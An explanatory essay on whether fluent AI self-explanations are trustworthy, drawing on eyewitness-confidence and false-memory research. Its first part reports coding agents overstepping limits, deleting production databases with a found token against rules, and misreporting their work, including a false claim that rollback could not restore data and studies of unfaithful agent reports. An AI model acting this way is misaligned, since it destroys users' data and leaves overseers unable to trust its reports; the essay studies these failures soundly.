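# Why fluent AI self-explanations may be less trustworthy than halting ones

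## What does an AI's account of its own actions claim, and what would make it true?

A self-explanation is an AI system's account of what it did or why. People ask for one when a chatbot gives a strange answer, or when a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) breaks something. Current systems almost always supply one, and it is usually coherent, confident and detailed. Whether explanations with those qualities are more accurate is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied a similar question for decades in eyewitnesses and in people who confess to crimes they did not commit. Computer scientists have recently begun to test what language models write about themselves.

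### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command, `volumeDelete`, to Railway, the company that hosted the data. This deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

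Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The reply quoted an instruction never to guess and continued, "that's exactly what I did." According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments used the same volume or reading Railway's documentation. It had acted on its own to "fix" the mismatch, despite a rule on destructive commands that the reply also quoted. The reply ended with a neat list of failings under the line "I violated every principle I was given."

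Crane published this as a confession, with the agent "on the record, in writing", but some of the press was warier. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised skepticism because some of the details came from the chatbot. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* called the text slick and doubted that a chatbot that had just made a major mistake could assign blame accurately.

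### Actions, causes and internal states

The confession runs together three kinds of claim, and it takes different evidence to settle each.

Some of the confession's claims are about actions: the agent deleted a volume, nobody had asked it to, and it did not read the documentation. Logs can settle these claims, because the software around an agent records each command as the agent issues it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete` on a production volume. Crane reports that the rules in the confession are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with the project's own.

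Even here, the confession is slightly overstated. The agent described deleting a database volume as irreversible. Railway's interface had no undo for that command at the time, but Railway recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The rule that the agent quoted also covers commands for git, a system for tracking versions of code, whereas the deletion was a web request to a hosting company, so it is debatable whether the agent broke the rule or only its spirit.

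Other sentences are about causes. The agent wrote that it deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch. That is true only if removing the mismatch, and changing nothing else, would have made the deletion less likely. An investigator could test this by restarting the agent many times from the moment before the command, with and without the mismatch, and counting the deletions. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes such a test, yet both give much the same cause as the confession. Their agreement adds little evidence if they took the cause from the confession.

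The remaining sentences are claims about the model's state at the time, that it guessed and did not understand what it was doing. The sentence about guessing is roughly true if the model's computation represented the volume as belonging to staging. But the agent could have sent the same command, and left the same log, if nothing in the computation dealt with the scope of the deletion. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difficulty by comparing two outcomes. When an agent oversteps its authorization, an observer can write that success mattered more to it than the limit did. If the agent had stopped, the same observer could have written that it understood the limit and respected it. Because an observer can fit a story to either outcome, the fit is very weak evidence for the story.

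An earlier incident shows another difference between the kinds of claim, which is whether the user can test them. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes (Fortune, 2025). It admitted to running unauthorized commands and to panicking, and it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The claim about the rollback was wrong, and Lemkin could find that out by trying. He had no comparable way to test whether the agent had panicked. Other agents have made similar apologies. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered a Claude Code agent that apologized after deleting 48,000 files in under two minutes.

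Claims about actions are the easiest to check, yet they are often false or unsupported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. One agent in the paper's wider collection reported that the number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14, but the directory held 10.

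The same researchers sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 25 of these presented a cause that nobody had established. In one case, an assessment during the work had suggested that an audio component *might* not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio, although nothing learned in between had isolated that component as the fault.

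A report can also leave out most of the work even if every line in it is true. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) treats an agent's plan, log and final report as separate records. The agent writes the plan and the report, but not the log. Across 5,851 sessions, reports referred to about one logged action in eleven. The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human check found unsupported. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, and its errors are a reason for caution about using another model to check reports.

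A reason that an agent logs as it works is still a claim about what caused its actions, rather than about what it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a log but acknowledges that the entries record what the agent reports about its reasoning, which may be a rationalization. The log can still reveal mismatches between stated reasons and actions. For example, an agent that writes that it is ruling out a fault in the network's address lookup should then run some address lookups.

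### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "I violated every", tokens such as "rule" and "principle" would get high probabilities and "banana" a very low one. The model produced both the confession and the command that deleted the database this way.

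For an agent, the text so far includes its instructions, the user's messages, and its own earlier commands with their results. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model could therefore work from a written trace of the deletion, but that trace did not contain the computation that had made the deletion command probable. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) drew a strong conclusion from this: an explanation is only another run of the model and cannot reflect a process the model has no access to. Sarkar called such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the thing they explain. Experiments are needed to determine how much access a model has.

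Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer. A model that has to multiply 17 by 24 might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. The model computes its answer from a text that includes those lines, so they can affect it. If someone changed 340 to 350, the answer might well become 418. An explanation that follows the answer cannot have affected it, although Sarkar notes that a request for an explanation can if it comes with the question, because the model then has the request in its input when it answers. Even when an explanation comes first, as a chain of thought does, it may not have affected the answer, or may not have been the only cause.

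The PocketOS confession came after the event, in answer to a question, and the wording of a question can shape the reply. Reasoning recorded before the event would be better evidence, but it is often missing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning text in only 11.5% of sessions. That text had a median length of 40 characters, so it looks more like a summary than a full chain of thought.

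### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer or action. It is plausible if it sounds reasonable to a reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

A model that screens loan applications rejects one and cites the applicant's low income. If doubling the income doesn't change the decision but changing the postcode does, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Another model labels a product review as negative and explains that the review contains the word "Tuesday". If deleting "Tuesday" flips the label and deleting other words does not, the explanation is faithful, though it sounds absurd. It is also much more useful than a sensible-sounding one, because the owner can learn from it that the model is broken.

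Plausibility depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson while a doctor spots the bad reasoning. Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model, so no amount of careful reading can establish it. (Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful" more broadly, for any claim about the work that the records contradict or fail to support.)

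### Fluent and halting accounts

A fluent account is coherent, confident and detailed, with few hedges, gaps or corrections. It is coherent if its parts fit together into one story. In the confession, a mismatch leads to a guess, the guess to a deletion, and the deletion to remorse. An account is confident if it states things without qualifiers like "perhaps" or "as far as I can tell", and detailed if it gives particulars, such as the quoted rules and the unread documentation. These properties often occur together, but not always, since a horoscope is confident with almost no detail and a raw log is detailed but isn't coherent in this sense.

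A halting account contains hedges, admitted gaps or corrections. In speech it also contains pauses and fillers, which can be signs that a memory is hard to recall. Text from a model has no real equivalent, because a delay on the screen may only mean that the servers are busy, and the model generates "um" as it does any other token. A written account can be halting only in its wording, as in "probably", "I can't tell from the log" or "no, that command failed".

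The PocketOS confession is a fluent account, though its many admitted failures can make it look halting. "I guessed" and "I didn't verify" are flat assertions about a past lack of certainty, made without any doubt about whether the guess took place. A halting version might have read: "The log shows a `volumeDelete` call. I may have treated the volume as part of staging, but nothing I wrote beforehand says so, and I can't tell why I didn't ask first." That version is less satisfying to read and claims much less.

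### Discrimination and calibration

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses two measures of how confidence relates to truth, in both people and models. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that are correct. Discrimination, which psychologists often call sensitivity, is how well a cue separates true statements from false ones.

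Suppose Ann and Ben each make ten statements and attach a confidence to each statement. Seven of each person's statements are true.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Seven true statements | all at 70% | six at 95%, one at 80% |
| Three false statements | all at 70% | one at 95%, two at 80% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 90.5% |
| Share of statements that are true | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.76 |

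Ann is perfectly calibrated on average but gives no cue to which three statements are wrong. Ben is badly overconfident, as models are usually found to be when they put their confidence into words, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But a listener who discards everything Ben rates at 80% removes two errors and loses only one truth. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, makes the same point with two imaginary models and observes that the less useful one gets the better standard calibration score.

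The last row of the table measures discrimination as AUROC. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) defines AUROC for confidence as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. A perfect cue scores 1, and chance is 0.5. Seven true and three false statements make 21 pairs. For Ben, the true statement has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the false one does in 1, and the two tie in 8. Counting each tie as half gives 16 out of 21, or 0.76. All of Ann's pairs are ties, so her score is 0.5.

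The figure can vary a lot with the subject matter. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, which covers 33 models, describes one whose stated confidence scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance. A reader who had learned to trust that model's confidence on applied questions would also trust it on natural science, where it would not help them.

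### Three hypotheses about fluency

Fluency can replace stated confidence in this calculation. A researcher would rate each account for fluency, independently establish which accounts are true, and then measure how often the true account is the more fluent one in a random pair of one true and one false account.

If fluency signals accuracy, the AUROC will be above 0.5. Most listeners assume it does, and with decent reason, because people can usually be direct and detailed when they have the information but have to hedge when they don't.

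If fluency is uninformative, the figure will be near 0.5. That could happen if a model writes polished prose regardless of the subject or what evidence it has. Its accounts would then resemble Ann's statements, which are all delivered in the same tone, with nothing to mark the false ones.

If fluency signals error, the figure will fall below 0.5. It could signal error because a speaker with only partial access to the causes of its actions would leave gaps in a truthful account of them. If the account has no gaps, something other than that access has filled them.

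The answer may depend on the kind of claim. An agent can copy a command's name from its log, so a specific, confident statement about what it ran could easily be more reliable than a vague one. But it has no similar record of why it ran the command unless it wrote its reasons down beforehand, and even then the written reasons may not be the ones that led it to run the command.

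## Are confident, fluent witnesses more accurate?

Psychologists used to think that an eyewitness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Many now think it is a good guide when the witness first identifies a suspect, provided the police have run the identification properly, but a much worse one later. A smaller set of experiments on how witnesses recall the details of a crime has found more pauses and hedges in wrong statements than in right ones.

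### Weak correlations and accurate witnesses

In a typical lineup experiment, volunteers watch a staged crime and then see photographs of several people. One is the suspect, and the rest are fillers, whom police in a real case would know to be innocent. The culprit appears in about half of the lineups. Each witness picks someone or rejects the lineup, then rates their confidence in that decision.

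At first, researchers measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, scoring each decision 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The early studies mostly found correlations between 0 and .20. In 1995, Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of about .41 among witnesses who had picked someone. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) points out that .41 lies between the usual benchmarks for a medium and a large effect. Later papers nonetheless cited the meta-analysis as evidence of a weak relationship, and several American courts also considered the relationship weak. Jury instructions in New Jersey call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy."

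Even a low correlation would not have justified that conclusion, because a correlation depends on how much confidence varies as well as on how closely it matches accuracy. Suppose half of the witnesses say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, and the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. They are perfectly calibrated, but the correlation is only about .22. (For perfectly calibrated witnesses, the correlation equals the standard deviation of confidence divided by the standard deviation of accuracy, which here is 0.10/0.46.) If half had said 0% and always been wrong, and half had said 100% and always been right, they would also be perfectly calibrated, but the correlation would be 1. Juslin, Olsson and Winman made the general point in 1996.

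Wixted and Wells illustrate it with invented data on 30 witnesses who picked someone from a lineup and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Confidence | Correct, out of all picks | Correct, out of picks of the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 4 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

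The correlation across all 30 witnesses is .36, slightly lower than Sporer and colleagues found. Yet the most confident witnesses are right 80% of the time, and the least confident only 33%. The AUROC is 0.70, so confidence separates right picks from wrong ones moderately well.

The last column leaves out witnesses who picked a filler. Wixted and Wells prefer this method because nobody prosecutes a filler, so a jury only needs to know how often picks of a suspect are correct. It makes a big difference to the accuracy figures. In another of their examples, 80 witnesses confidently pick the culprit from eight-person lineups, and 80 others confidently pick someone from lineups that don't contain the culprit, so only half of the picks are correct. But if the lineups are fair, only about one in eight of the wrong picks, or 10, will be of the innocent suspect. Leaving out the other 70, which are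 of fillers, raises the same witnesses' accuracy from 50% to 89% (80 correct picks out of 90).

Wixted and Wells averaged the results of 15 experiments that measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100%, counting only witnesses who picked the suspect. Witnesses who were 90–100% confident were right 97.1% of the time, and those who were 0–20% confident were right 63.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Wixted and Wells also obtained the original data for three of the experiments in the 1995 meta-analysis. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy in those three was only .37, but the most confident witnesses were right 97.0% of the time.

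In one of the 15 experiments, by Brewer and Wells, accuracy was 84.9% at the top of the confidence scale and 26.6% at the bottom when picks of fillers counted as errors. These figures are more relevant to explanations, because an explanation doesn't come with a set of answers already known to be wrong. The relationship between confidence and accuracy is strong on either count, but the 97% figure is partly due to the lineup, where picks of fillers can be ruled out as errors in advance.

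Police lineups may also contain the culprit less often than laboratory ones, which makes any identification less trustworthy. A study of 348 lineups in Houston estimated that the suspect was guilty in only 35% of them. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so these witnesses probably picked an innocent suspect about a fifth as often as a filler, or about three times. About 69 of the 72 suspect identifications (96%) were therefore probably correct. This estimate assumes that the lineups were fair, which the researchers checked for a random sample of 30.

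### Pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells restrict their claim about confident witnesses to identifications that meet five conditions, which they call pristine:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect. If everyone in it is a suspect, a witness who guesses can't give an answer that the police know to be wrong.
2. The suspect does not stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache, the fillers need moustaches too.
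3. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there, so that the witness doesn't feel obliged to pick someone.
4. The officer does not know which person is the suspect and so cannot give it away, even by accident.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

These conditions are meant to keep the police's beliefs from influencing the witness's answer. If they aren't met, a witness can be sincerely confident for reasons that have little to do with memory. Colloff, Wade and Strange tested this in 2016 with a culprit who had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. High-confidence identifications of the suspect were right about 66% of the time when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, and about 86% of the time in fair lineups. The 86% is still well below the roughly 95% found in most other experiments, and Wixted and Wells say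 they see no obvious reason for the gap.

According to Wixted and Wells, an identification that a witness makes with low confidence is prone to error however well or badly the police run the lineup. Hesitation is therefore informative in more settings than confidence, which is reassuring only if the police ran the lineup well.

The relationship between confidence and accuracy is also weak for witnesses who reject a lineup. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (2023) lists picking someone as a condition for confidence to be informative. The relationship is weaker for children, too.

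### The dispute over confident witnesses

Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept that confident witnesses are more accurate on average. But they object that police and jurors have to judge a single identification, often without being able to find out whether the lineup was fair. If it wasn't, an average from fair lineups may be misleading.

In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) challenge Wixted and Wells's use of real cases. DNA tests have cleared hundreds of people convicted in American courts, many of them after a confident witness identified them at trial. Wixted and Wells write that most of these witnesses had low confidence when they first identified the defendant. If so, that low confidence would have been a warning that the identification might be wrong, and the cases would support their view.

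The claim goes back to trial records that Garrett, one of the critics, obtained for 161 cases of mistaken identification. In 34 of them (21%), a witness testified to having been unsure at first. Adding cases in which a witness had first picked someone else, picked nobody or claimed never to have seen the culprit's face brings the total to 91 (57%). For the remaining cases, the records do not establish how confident the witness was at first. Only four cases had a complete recording of the identification, and even the 34 admissions of doubt relied on what witnesses remembered at trial about their earlier confidence. The critics are right that the exonerations can't show how often witnesses were certain and wrong at the start, although they do show that witnesses can be certain and wrong in court.

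Berkowitz and colleagues also argue that the first official test may not be the first test of a witness's memory. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a different assault. The clerk decides that the man in the photograph is the attacker and confidently picks him from a lineup. The police could follow all five rules and still record an answer contaminated by the photograph. *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* raises the same problem for interviews, where something a witness heard beforehand can corrupt the report even if the interviewer uses the best methods.

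Some witnesses are also worse than others at knowing when they are right. In research that Berkowitz and colleagues cite, people who were poor at recognizing faces were correct only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2021) reply in *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence* that they never claimed "confidence trumps all" and that quotations were taken out of context. In *Eyewitness confidence may not be ready for the courts*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that Wixted's group recognizes exceptions, but cite newer laboratory work that casts doubt on confident first identifications. Other researchers think the five conditions are too strict. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, whose commentary appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*,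 argue that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions are not pristine.

More recent results are mixed. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) reports that poor viewing conditions make confident identifications much rarer but only slightly less accurate, which suggests that people who had a bad view tend to know it. But *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025), which used more realistic films and tested both children and adults, found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. One experiment doesn't outweigh fifteen, but it is a reason not to assume that the 97% figure always holds.

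Evidence from police files gives more support to a link between confidence and accuracy, at least up to moderate confidence. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) examined real cases in which officers had shown the witness a single suspect. The other evidence against the suspect tended to be stronger when the witness was more confident, but it was no stronger at high confidence than at moderate.

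The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both treat low confidence at a first identification as a sign that the witness may be wrong, and both distrust the confidence a witness expresses in court. They disagree about how often a witness who is certain at the first identification is wrong, a question that old case files can't settle.

### Pauses and hedges in recall

Picking a face is a single decision, but an account of an event contains many statements, some right and some wrong. An account also offers more cues than a confidence rating, because the witness gives some answers at once and others after a pause or with an "I think."

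*Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson, 2019) tested whether these retrieval-effort cues indicate errors. The researchers showed 22 psychology students a one-minute film of a man stabbing another man at a bus stop. An interviewer asked each student to describe the film freely, then asked open questions such as how the victim was dressed. The main analysis used only the answers to the questions, a procedure called cued recall. After the interview, the students heard the details they had reported and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100%.

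Coders compared the statements with the film and kept only those they could check, such as "he wore sneakers" but not "he was cold". They also dropped statements that were partly right and partly wrong. Other coders, who did not know which statements were correct, counted hedges ("I think", "maybe"), word fillers ("well", "you know", "let's see") and non-word fillers ("uh", "hm"). The researchers used video software to find delays, which they defined as pauses of more than two seconds before or during an answer. They also measured response latency, the exact time before each answer began.

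Incorrect statements contained more of these cues. The table shows results from logistic regression, which models the odds that a statement is correct. The middle column gives coefficients from models with one predictor each, and a negative coefficient means the odds fall as the cue increases. The last column comes from a model with four predictors together and gives the factor by which the odds multiply when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

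| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Odds ratio in the joint model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Delays, each | −0.97 | 0.70 (0.56–0.89) |
| Hedges, each | −0.64 | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) |
| Word fillers, each | −0.33 | 0.93 (0.75–1.17) |
| Non-word fillers, each | −0.23 (not significant) | left out |
| Response latency, per second | −0.21 | left out |
| Confidence, per percentage point | 0.02 | 1.47 (1.11–1.94) |

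The joint model's coefficients, on the same scale as the middle column, are −0.69 for delays, −0.35 for hedges, −0.11 for word fillers and 0.01 for confidence. Delays, hedges and confidence each add information that the others lack, but word fillers do not reliably add any.

The coefficients are easier to understand as probabilities. In the model with only hedges, the intercept is 1.72, so the odds that a statement with no hedges is correct are e^1.72, or about 5.6 to 1, which is a probability of 85%. One hedge lowers the probability to 75%, and two lower it to 61%. In the model with only delays, one delay lowers it from 83% to 65%. Halting statements in this experiment were therefore less reliable than fluent ones but still more likely to be right than wrong, so a listener who ignored every hedged statement would have ignored many correct ones.

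Delays predicted accuracy better than exact latency did. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest this is because people often keep retrieving a memory after they start speaking. Latency measures only the silence before the first word, so it misses later delays when a witness starts promptly and then gets stuck.

In the text, the researchers count 275 correct and 103 incorrect statements with confidence ratings, 378 in total, but their table of models lists 478 observations. The table is almost certainly right, and "275" is probably a misprint for 375. In a model without predictors, the intercept should be close to the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect statements. The published intercept is 1.29, which matches 375 correct statements, whereas 275 would give 0.98. A more serious limitation is that all 478 statements came from 22 students, who gave them minutes after a short film.

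The results largely replicate a 2018 experiment by Lindholm and colleagues. In that experiment, though, confidence did not help predict accuracy once the model included the effort cues, and here it did.

### Why ease feels like truth

Gustafsson and colleagues explain the pattern with cue-utilization theory, which the psychologist Koriat developed. According to this theory, people cannot directly inspect the strength of a memory, so they infer it, mainly from how quickly and easily the memory comes to mind. Someone who recalls at once that a hat was green feels surer than someone who has to search for the color. This inference usually works because accurate memories tend to come to mind more easily.

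In the 2019 experiment, delays and hedges accounted for 57% of the statistical relationship between accuracy and confidence, which is consistent with the theory. That figure doesn't establish whether the delays and hedges come before the witness's level of confidence or after it. A witness may say "I think" because the memory was hard to find, or because they already feel unsure for some other reason.

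A 1993 experiment by Kelley and Lindsay gives better evidence about causes, because it changed how easily answers came to mind. Before a general knowledge test, participants saw possible answers to some of the questions. They later gave those answers faster and with more confidence, whether they were right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve. If ease of recall raised their confidence, then anything else that makes a false answer easier to produce should also raise confidence in it.

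### Rehearsal and feedback

Repetition may matter, since real witnesses tell their story to the police, to friends and eventually to a court. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, interviewed 56 people right after they watched a film of an assault and again two weeks later. On four occasions between the interviews, half of them wrote down everything they remembered. The researchers analyzed 5,918 statements, about three-quarters of which were correct.

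After two weeks, delays and hedges were still more common in wrong statements, including among people who had rehearsed. The researchers had expected repetition to make wrong memories almost as easy to retrieve as right ones, so that pauses and hedges would lose their value as cues. With confidence and the other cues held constant, each hedge multiplied the odds of a correct statement by 0.71. That is a 29% drop in the odds, though Gustafsson and colleagues describe it as a drop in the likelihood of being correct. One hedge would lower a 75% chance of being right to about 68%.

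Some kinds of hesitation did not follow this pattern. Sounds such as "uh" were slightly more common in correct statements, and false starts and drawn-out words had no relationship with accuracy. Speakers may say "uh" while choosing their words or to keep their turn in a conversation, and neither has much to do with memory.

Repetition did affect confidence. Among people who had rehearsed, confidence in wrong statements rose by 6.5 percentage points between the interviews, compared with only 0.5 for right statements. Confidence in right statements probably rose less because it had little room to rise, as 61% of them were already rated 100% at the first interview. Among people not given the rehearsal task, confidence did not change significantly for either kind of statement. Confidence still predicted accuracy after two weeks, but the gap in confidence between right and wrong statements had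 narrowed among people who had rehearsed.

Both groups also used fewer delays and hedges at the second interview, even though one group had no rehearsal task. The researchers' main explanation is that the first interview served as a rehearsal, since participants went over the same details up to three times. They expect further repetition would eventually remove the difference between right and wrong statements, but two weeks was not long enough to test this.

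A remark from someone else can raise confidence much faster. Wells and Bradfield showed this in 1998, in work that Wixted and Wells discuss. Witnesses who had picked the wrong person were told something like "Good, you identified the suspect." They became more confident and overstated how confident they had been before the comment. They also remembered getting a better view of the culprit and paying more attention. A later meta-analysis of such experiments found that confidence rose by about one standard deviation. The effect is smaller for witnesses who picked the right person, so the feedback makes mistaken witnesses harder to tell from accurate ones.

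Witnesses don't seem to notice the effect of feedback. Most of the witnesses Wells and Bradfield asked said the comment hadn't influenced their answers, but it had influenced them as much as it influenced those who thought it might have. People may also give feedback without noticing. Garrioch and Brimacombe led some lineup administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although the culprit was never in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. The administrators had a script, and all of them thought they had given no feedback.

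Hesitation is therefore most useful as a sign of error when an account is fresh. Its absence means less later, because rehearsal and approval can make a mistaken witness more certain without improving the memory. The experiments establish this only for stated confidence. It is a reasonable prediction for pauses and hedges too, but the 2022 experiment found them still informative after rehearsal and did not test feedback. Approval doesn't change the witness's choice, but an interviewer who suggests details can also change the content of the memory.

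The case of Jennifer Thompson, which Wixted and Wells describe, shows how much a witness's account can change. When Thompson first picked out Ronald Cotton's photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police gave her confirming feedback, and her confidence grew. In 1985 a jury convicted Cotton of rape, largely because Thompson confidently identified him in court. DNA evidence cleared him after more than ten years in prison. In 2000, Thompson wrote in the New York Times that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs.

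## How do false memories and false confessions acquire their detail?

Suggestion can change both what a witness remembers and how sure they feel. People who receive misleading information after an event often report it later as part of the event, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. Similarly, during interrogation, innocent suspects have confessed in convincing detail to crimes they knew nothing about.

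### The missing yield sign

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus did much of the early work on the misinformation effect. *Qualities of the Unreal* (Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus, 1986) reports a misinformation experiment with 175 students at the University of Washington.

The students watched 20 slides of a traffic accident involving a pedestrian. One slide showed a red Datsun at an intersection. Ninety students saw a yield sign at the corner, while the other 85 saw an otherwise identical slide with a bare signpost. After 15 minutes of unrelated activity, everyone answered 17 yes-or-no questions about the slides. For the 85 who had seen the bare post, the last question was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the yield sign. Because they were trying to remember the other car, they had no particular reason to question the sign.

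After another five-minute task, the students said whether they had seen each of six objects, including the yield sign, and described the ones they reported seeing. Of the 90 who had seen the sign, 68 (76%) reported it, as did 21 of the 85 who hadn't (25%). No group saw the bare post without also receiving the suggestion, so some of those 21 may have reported a sign just because intersections often have one.

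Schooler and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, misinformation was more effective when it came after a delay, appeared in a parenthetical clause, or concerned an object that didn't stand out. Warning people about misinformation, or attributing it to an unreliable source, made it less effective. These findings fit the idea that people resist a suggestion when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember.

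Loftus and Hoffman (1989) point out that people can also give the same wrong answer for different reasons. One student who ticks "yes" might never have noticed the corner and might now picture a sign there. Another might remember a bare post but conclude that the questionnaire must be right. Only the first has anything like a false memory.

### How a suggestion comes to feel remembered

The usual explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. According to this account, memories don't come with reliable labels such as "saw it" or "read it", so people infer the source from what the memory is like.

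In 1981, Johnson and Raye proposed one account of how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined. They suggested that memories of perceived things contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined things contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Brain imaging gives this some support. *How to tell if a particular memory is true or false* reports more sensory activity for true memories than for false ones, although most of the studies used word lists instead of events.

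Someone who can picture a sign's color and position will therefore usually be right to conclude that they saw it. But a student who reads about a yield sign may answer the question by picturing one at the corner. When the image comes back a few minutes later, it fits the scene, so the student may mistake it for part of the slide and report it without lying or even guessing.

### Longer, more hedged and less vivid

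Schooler and colleagues examined whether descriptions of the suggested sign differed from descriptions of the real one. Two raters read all 89 descriptions and noted what each contained.

| | Saw the sign (68 people) | Only had it suggested (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 18.3 words | 25.1 words |
| Mentions color, size or another sensory property | 41% | 19% |
| Mentions the sign's position | 59% | 52% |
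| Mentions the student's own thoughts or attention | 3% | 29% |
| Mentions what the sign was for | 1% | 14% |
| Contains a hedge | 12% | 38% |

The students who had only been told about the sign were also a little less confident than those who had seen it, averaging 2.57 against 2.84 on a three-point scale. Both groups wrote about equally long descriptions of a white building that had been in the slides, so the first group weren't just wordier people. Their descriptions of the sign were still longer when the researchers held confidence constant.

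The false descriptions here were longer and more hedged than the true ones, and had less sensory detail. This complicates the idea of a fluent account, since a long description can look detailed when much of it is about why there would have been a sign or what the writer was thinking. Schooler and colleagues suggest that some of the misled students sensed that their image was thin, and compensated "in longwindedness for what they lacked in vividness."

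Hedging was only a modest cue, though. About 8 of the 68 real descriptions contained a hedge, as did 8 of the 21 suggested ones, so a hedged description was equally likely to be real or suggested. An unhedged one was real 82% of the time (60 of 73). Hedging alone would have an AUROC of about 0.63.

A second experiment, with 177 high school students and a stop sign, gave similar results. Descriptions of the suggested sign averaged about 12 words, compared with 7 for the real one, and about 13% contained hedges, compared with 2%. The researchers also varied the misleading question. Some students read a question that placed the stop sign at the intersection, and others had to say whether the Datsun was the same red as the stop sign. Among students who then reported the sign, 58% of those given the color question mentioned that it was red, compared with 38% of those given the other question.

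That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and anyone can guess that a stop sign is red. But it indicates how a questioner, by asking about the sign's color, might give the witness exactly the sort of detail that is supposed to mark a real memory.

Readers could make little use of these differences. Sixteen students tried to sort 42 descriptions from the first experiment into real and suggested, half of them real, and got about 60% right. Schooler and colleagues then told another group what to look for, including length, hedges and sensory detail. This group identified more of the suggested descriptions than students without hints did (60% against 50%), but the same share of real ones (63%). With descriptions from the second experiment, students given the hints identified 52% of the suggested descriptions and 57% of the real ones, barely better than chance.

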